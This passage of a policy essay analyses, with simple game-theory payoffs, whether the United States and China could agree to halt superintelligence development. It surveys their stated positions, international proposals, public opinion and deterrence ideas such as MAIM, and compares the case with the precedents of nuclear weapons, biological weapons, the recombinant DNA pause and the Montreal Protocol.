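If the rival halts, halting is better when 5 > 10 − 110p, which is when p is above about 4.5%. If the rival races, racing is always better, by 5(1 − p), because the country faces the risk of catastrophe either way and racing gives it a share of the lead.

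When the risk is below 4.5%, the countries face the prisoner's dilemma that Oh describes. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing, but if both race, both end up worse off than if both had halted. At a risk of 2%, for example, each gets 2.9 instead of 5. Even perfect inspections would not be enough to solve this, because a government that was certain its rival had stopped would still want to race unless it had another reason to stop, such as sanctions.

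Above 4.5%, the two stable outcomes are that both countries halt or that both race, because in either case neither gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves his post to chase a hare. Demis Hassabis seems to see the race this way. According to the Labour peer Lord Hunt, Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit.

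How much trust a halt needs depends on the risk. Let q be the chance that the rival halts. Compared with racing, halting gains 110p − 5 if the rival halts and loses 5(1 − p) if it doesn't, so halting is better when

q > (1 − p) / (21p).

A government that puts the risk from superintelligence at 5% would have to be about 90% sure that its rival will halt before agreeing to halt itself. At 10% it would need to be 43% sure, and at 20% only 19%. A government that is very afraid of superintelligence could therefore accept fairly weak inspections, while one that is only a little worried would want nearly perfect ones.

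The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 20% and the other at 1%, the optimistic one will race, and the worried one then does better by racing too.

This conclusion assumes that a second racer adds no risk. If two countries racing are more dangerous than one, it may be better to stay out. Suppose the risk is 10% with one racer. If a second would raise it above about 14.3%, a country should halt even while its rival races. But a government might think, as some people at Anthropic do about their company, that the world is safer if the more careful side builds superintelligence first. That would give it another reason to race.

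### Where Washington and Beijing stand

President Trump seems to think the risk is far below 4.5%. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that the people who now say AI will kill everyone are the ones who said global warming would, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" is his administration's term for AI.) Someone who believes this would see proof that China had stopped as a chance to win.

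His administration's policy fits this view. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said America was "in a race to achieve global dominance", as quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a summit in India that the United States rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). At the UN, Trump said his country "totally rejects" any attempt to build "a globalist scheme" to control the technology. At home, he relies on the voluntary accord with six companies. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports.

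When he signed the accord, Trump also said that there would be a winner and a loser and "you're probably not going to have a second place", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. If two evenly matched countries race for a prize of 10 and the loser gets nothing, each can expect 5 on average, the same as for sharing the lead, so the lack of a second place does not by itself make racing more attractive. But Trump believes the United States is ahead, and that changes the calculation. If it had an 80% chance of winning, racing against China would be worth 8(1 − p) − 100p, and it would prefer a mutual halt only if the risk were above about 2.8%. Below that, it would reject a halt even if it knew China would comply.

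Chinese officials speak more warmly of international rules, but they don't want a slowdown either. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for one in September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive development". Xi Jinping said in July that no single country should dominate AI, and he has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating it. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks.

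Government advisers were blunter at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which covers much of what people who want to prohibit superintelligence fear. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross such limits. If so, Gao's narrow rule would need the same safety margin as a Western ban, and that margin might interfere with the development he wants to protect.

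China's other objection is that it would be agreeing to stay behind. In his September essay, Amodei called for both cooperation with China and continued limits on the chips it can buy. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society reasonably asks what safety cooperation would look like to Beijing while Washington restricts its access to computing power. If a halt that left China second were worth only 3 to it, China would prefer to halt alongside the United States only if the risk exceeded 6.4%, rather than 4.5%.

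Chip controls would make a halt easier to enforce, but it's doubtful that they make one more likely. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, because it was building its own supply. He thought this supply was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

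### What the two have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that in May they agreed to begin talks on AI between their governments. In September they agreed to hold the next talks in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to super intelligence and the Chinese one to AI.

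Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account calls for AI to stay under human control but doesn't mention any limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In 2024, Xi made a similar but narrower agreement with President Biden on decisions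 to use nuclear weapons, and little further cooperation followed.

The incident channel may not be working yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng don't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Three days before Trump and Xi met there, the US Commerce Department again tightened its limits on chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

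None of this restricts what either country may train, but it does resemble the first steps on the draft treaty's gradual path. Such small steps can help in a stag hunt, because each kept promise makes the next one easier to believe, but they help much less in a prisoner's dilemma. George Chen, a consultant who follows both countries' technology policy, told The Straits Times that the two countries may want to build trust by starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026).

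### What other governments have proposed

Leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures in September 2026, but neither the United States nor China joined them. Both are also missing from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November, and their absence weakens it. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta didn't sign. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the agreement contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

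Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate the Manchester Compact on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a speech his office published on 30 November, that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Unlike the signers of the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus and can't enforce what its members sign, so either country could weaken the text or ignore it. Burnham hasn't proposed a limit on capability, and any limit would have to come from what the members decide "control" requires.

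The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has set the most definite timetable. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. He had already called for such a framework in September, on the day Trump rejected global control, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also asked the United States and China to talk about AI as the Americans and Soviets talked about nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Guterres can propose a framework but can't make countries accept it, and the United States and China could each veto any Security Council attempt to impose one.

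These proposals could still be useful. If governments agree on what counts as a serious incident and let outsiders test models, they will have some of the institutions that a halt would need. No government with a leading AI industry has yet promised to stop at any particular point.

### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in all of them. In one of the five, a Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

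Politicians therefore wouldn't have to persuade the American public that there is a problem. But people who say AI is moving too fast may be thinking of their jobs or their children's homework, and may not have considered what they would give up for a halt. People who worry about a danger also don't always vote on it. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people feared nuclear power because they associated it with bombs that had destroyed cities, whereas people associate AI with harmless tools such as ChatGPT.

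Opinion elsewhere is less favourable to a halt. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while those in Asia and Latin America were more excited. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so public worry would probably move Washington sooner than Beijing. Some American politicians already want to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, said in November that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. A change of policy in Washington wouldn't be enough for a mutual halt, but it would leave only one of the two governments optimistic.

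### Threatening a rival's project

Governments might also hold each other back without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state could threaten to disable any rival's project that came close to superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

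In the situation Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a government learns through spying that a rival is close to a decisive lead. It fears that the rival will either dominate it or lose control of the system, so it sabotages the training run, perhaps with a cyberattack. If that fails, it might bomb the data centre. Because AI projects are easy to disrupt, every government expects its own attempt at a decisive lead to fail, and none makes a serious one. Hendrycks and colleagues write that this situation may soon exist and that they are not advocating attacks. They also suggest ways to keep it stable.

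Unlike appeals to shared danger, the proposal could restrain a government that isn't afraid of AI. Suppose a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%. Racing alone is then worth 10 − 2.2 = 7.8, more than the 5 it would get from halting. But if there is more than a 36% chance that somebody will wreck its project and leave the government with nothing, racing is worth less than 5. Sabotage could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which a halt is stable.

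The main criticism is that threats of this kind could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, particularly if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe was close, but warns that it risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them. A government would have to choose between attacking a nuclear-armed rival and letting it finish. The paper also finds it implausible that deterrence would stop AI permanently, although it might slow the development of the most advanced systems for a while.

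It would also be hard to decide when to attack. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a dangerous training run may look like an ordinary one. A government might bomb a data centre over an ordinary model, or wait until a dangerous one had escaped. The draft treaty would also allow attacks as a last resort, but its members would already have agreed on what was forbidden, and inspectors could often resolve suspicions before anyone attacked. Deterrence looks more useful as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one.

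### Nuclear weapons

The closest nuclear parallel to a halt in AI is a plan the United States proposed in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. The plan would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and the United States would have given up its own weapons once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, because otherwise it would be opening its territory and giving up its own project while its rival still had the bomb. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Lee's question about chips is a version of the Soviet complaint.

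Governments did better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, five states could keep the weapons they had, and the others promised not to get any and were offered help with civilian nuclear power in return. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count nuclear material and use seals and cameras to check that nobody diverts it. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

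The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty held in most places because enriching uranium takes large plants, and because many countries could rely on an ally's weapons. It failed where a government wanted the bomb badly enough. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq hid a programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The Standard reports that Kim Jong Un still insists that the United States accept his country as a nuclear power.

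But the treaty didn't stop the leading states, as a halt in AI would have to. Limits on testing are a better parallel, because a state that stops testing keeps its existing weapons but finds it harder to develop new ones, much as an AI developer would keep its existing models. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992 and China in 1996, even though the treaty banning all such tests has never taken effect. Seismometers can detect an underground explosion from far away, so neither had to rely on the other's promise. Both could also manage without further tests. The United States had already carried out more than a thousand, and computer simulations could replace some testing.

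Oh thinks AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, since private companies develop it and data centres are much smaller than enrichment plants. Frontier data centres are huge, though, so their size isn't the problem for now. The more worrying difference is that physics sets a minimum amount of enriched uranium for a bomb, while the number of chips needed to train a given model falls every year.

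### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when nobody checks whether countries are complying. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The convention, which took effect in 1975, banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but it had no inspectors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union built a secret programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

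The programme continued for nearly two decades. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and nobody could force them to open the site. A senior Biopreparat scientist described the programme to British intelligence when he defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had come from military work.

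Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in 1991. If the Soviet leaders thought the same, their behavior fits the game, in which a country that is sure its rival is racing will race too, even if the rival stopped years ago.

Most countries seem to have kept the Biological Weapons Convention, probably because germs are unreliable weapons and armies have others. Later negotiators tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly to protect military and commercial secrets. American and Chinese AI companies could raise the same objection. Hunt prefers to cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. It is a fairer model for a halt because its inspectors have confirmed the destruction of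 every stockpile that members declared. Even so, Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

Frontier training runs are easier to detect than germ laboratories, but research into better algorithms is not. A government could hide a few hundred researchers in an institute with an innocent official purpose far more easily than the Soviets hid tens of thousands of people. The Soviet case also shows that a program that large can stay secret for many years, which is worrying if a halt has to hold for a decade.

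### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists once paused some of their own research before anyone was hurt. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA) and put it into bacteria. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with safety rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments.

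Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, and there are no well-known violations. Only a few groups could do the experiments, and they knew one another. Journals and public funders could refuse to support anyone who ignored the request. The pause was also short, and scientists could work on other things during it. Oh adds that genetic engineering had little commercial value at the time.

By 1977, however, several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, and researchers in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that the US authorities hadn't yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work, and no harm resulted. But after only about two years, the prospect of a valuable product had led a respected laboratory to break the rules. AI developers already have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

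The pause is still good evidence that people can act on a danger they have only imagined. The rules were stricter than necessary, and the authorities relaxed them within a few years as experiments went well. A halt on superintelligence couldn't end in quite the same way. Biologists could test their fears on weakened bacteria in a sealed room, but nobody knows whether tests on a weaker AI would show how a much stronger one would behave.

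### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful restraint of the four is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. It limits chemicals called CFCs, which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments first agreed only to cut them by half. They tightened the limits as the evidence improved, eventually requiring rich countries to stop producing CFCs almost completely by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every member of the UN has joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it first controlled.

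Members report what they make, import and export each year. They also restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, much as members of the draft AI treaty would refuse to sell chips to non-members. A fund pays poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Scientists can measure the chemicals in the atmosphere, a check that no government can falsify. In 2018, one team reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again.

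The Montreal Protocol held largely because CFCs had substitutes, so people could keep their refrigerators. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. If superintelligence development were halted, existing models and specialised AI might serve as substitutes, but they can't replace the profits investors hope to earn from superintelligence or the power a government might expect from it.

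The protocol also gives some support for starting with a modest limit. Governments signed it before scientists had fully established what was causing the hole in the ozone layer, so once the cause was clear, governments already had an agreement they could strengthen. Negotiators could do the same with AI, provided that the stricter limits take effect before anyone builds the dangerous models.

### AI beside the precedents

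Frontier AI has few developers, and its largest training runs are easy to see. Both conditions made restraint easier in the past. But the potential profit from AI is much larger than in any of the four cases, and governments also expect a military advantage. None of those cases involved countries giving up, for decades, something they expected to be both enormously profitable and decisive in war.

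| Case | Visibility | Number of makers | Profit | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High for enrichment plants and tests | Nine states | Little commercial profit; great military value | Protection by allies; simulations instead of tests |
| Biological weapons | Low, because the laboratories look ordinary | A few states | Little commercial profit; doubtful military value | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
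| Recombinant DNA | Low from outside; fairly high among colleagues | Few laboratories | Little in 1974; much more within three years | Other experiments; safer methods |
| CFCs | High, through trade records and the atmosphere | A small number of large companies | Moderate, and replaceable | Good ones within a few years |
| Frontier AI | High for large training runs, but falling; low for research | About a dozen companies, mostly American or Chinese | Enormous, with great expected military value | Existing models and specialised AI, for many uses but not all |
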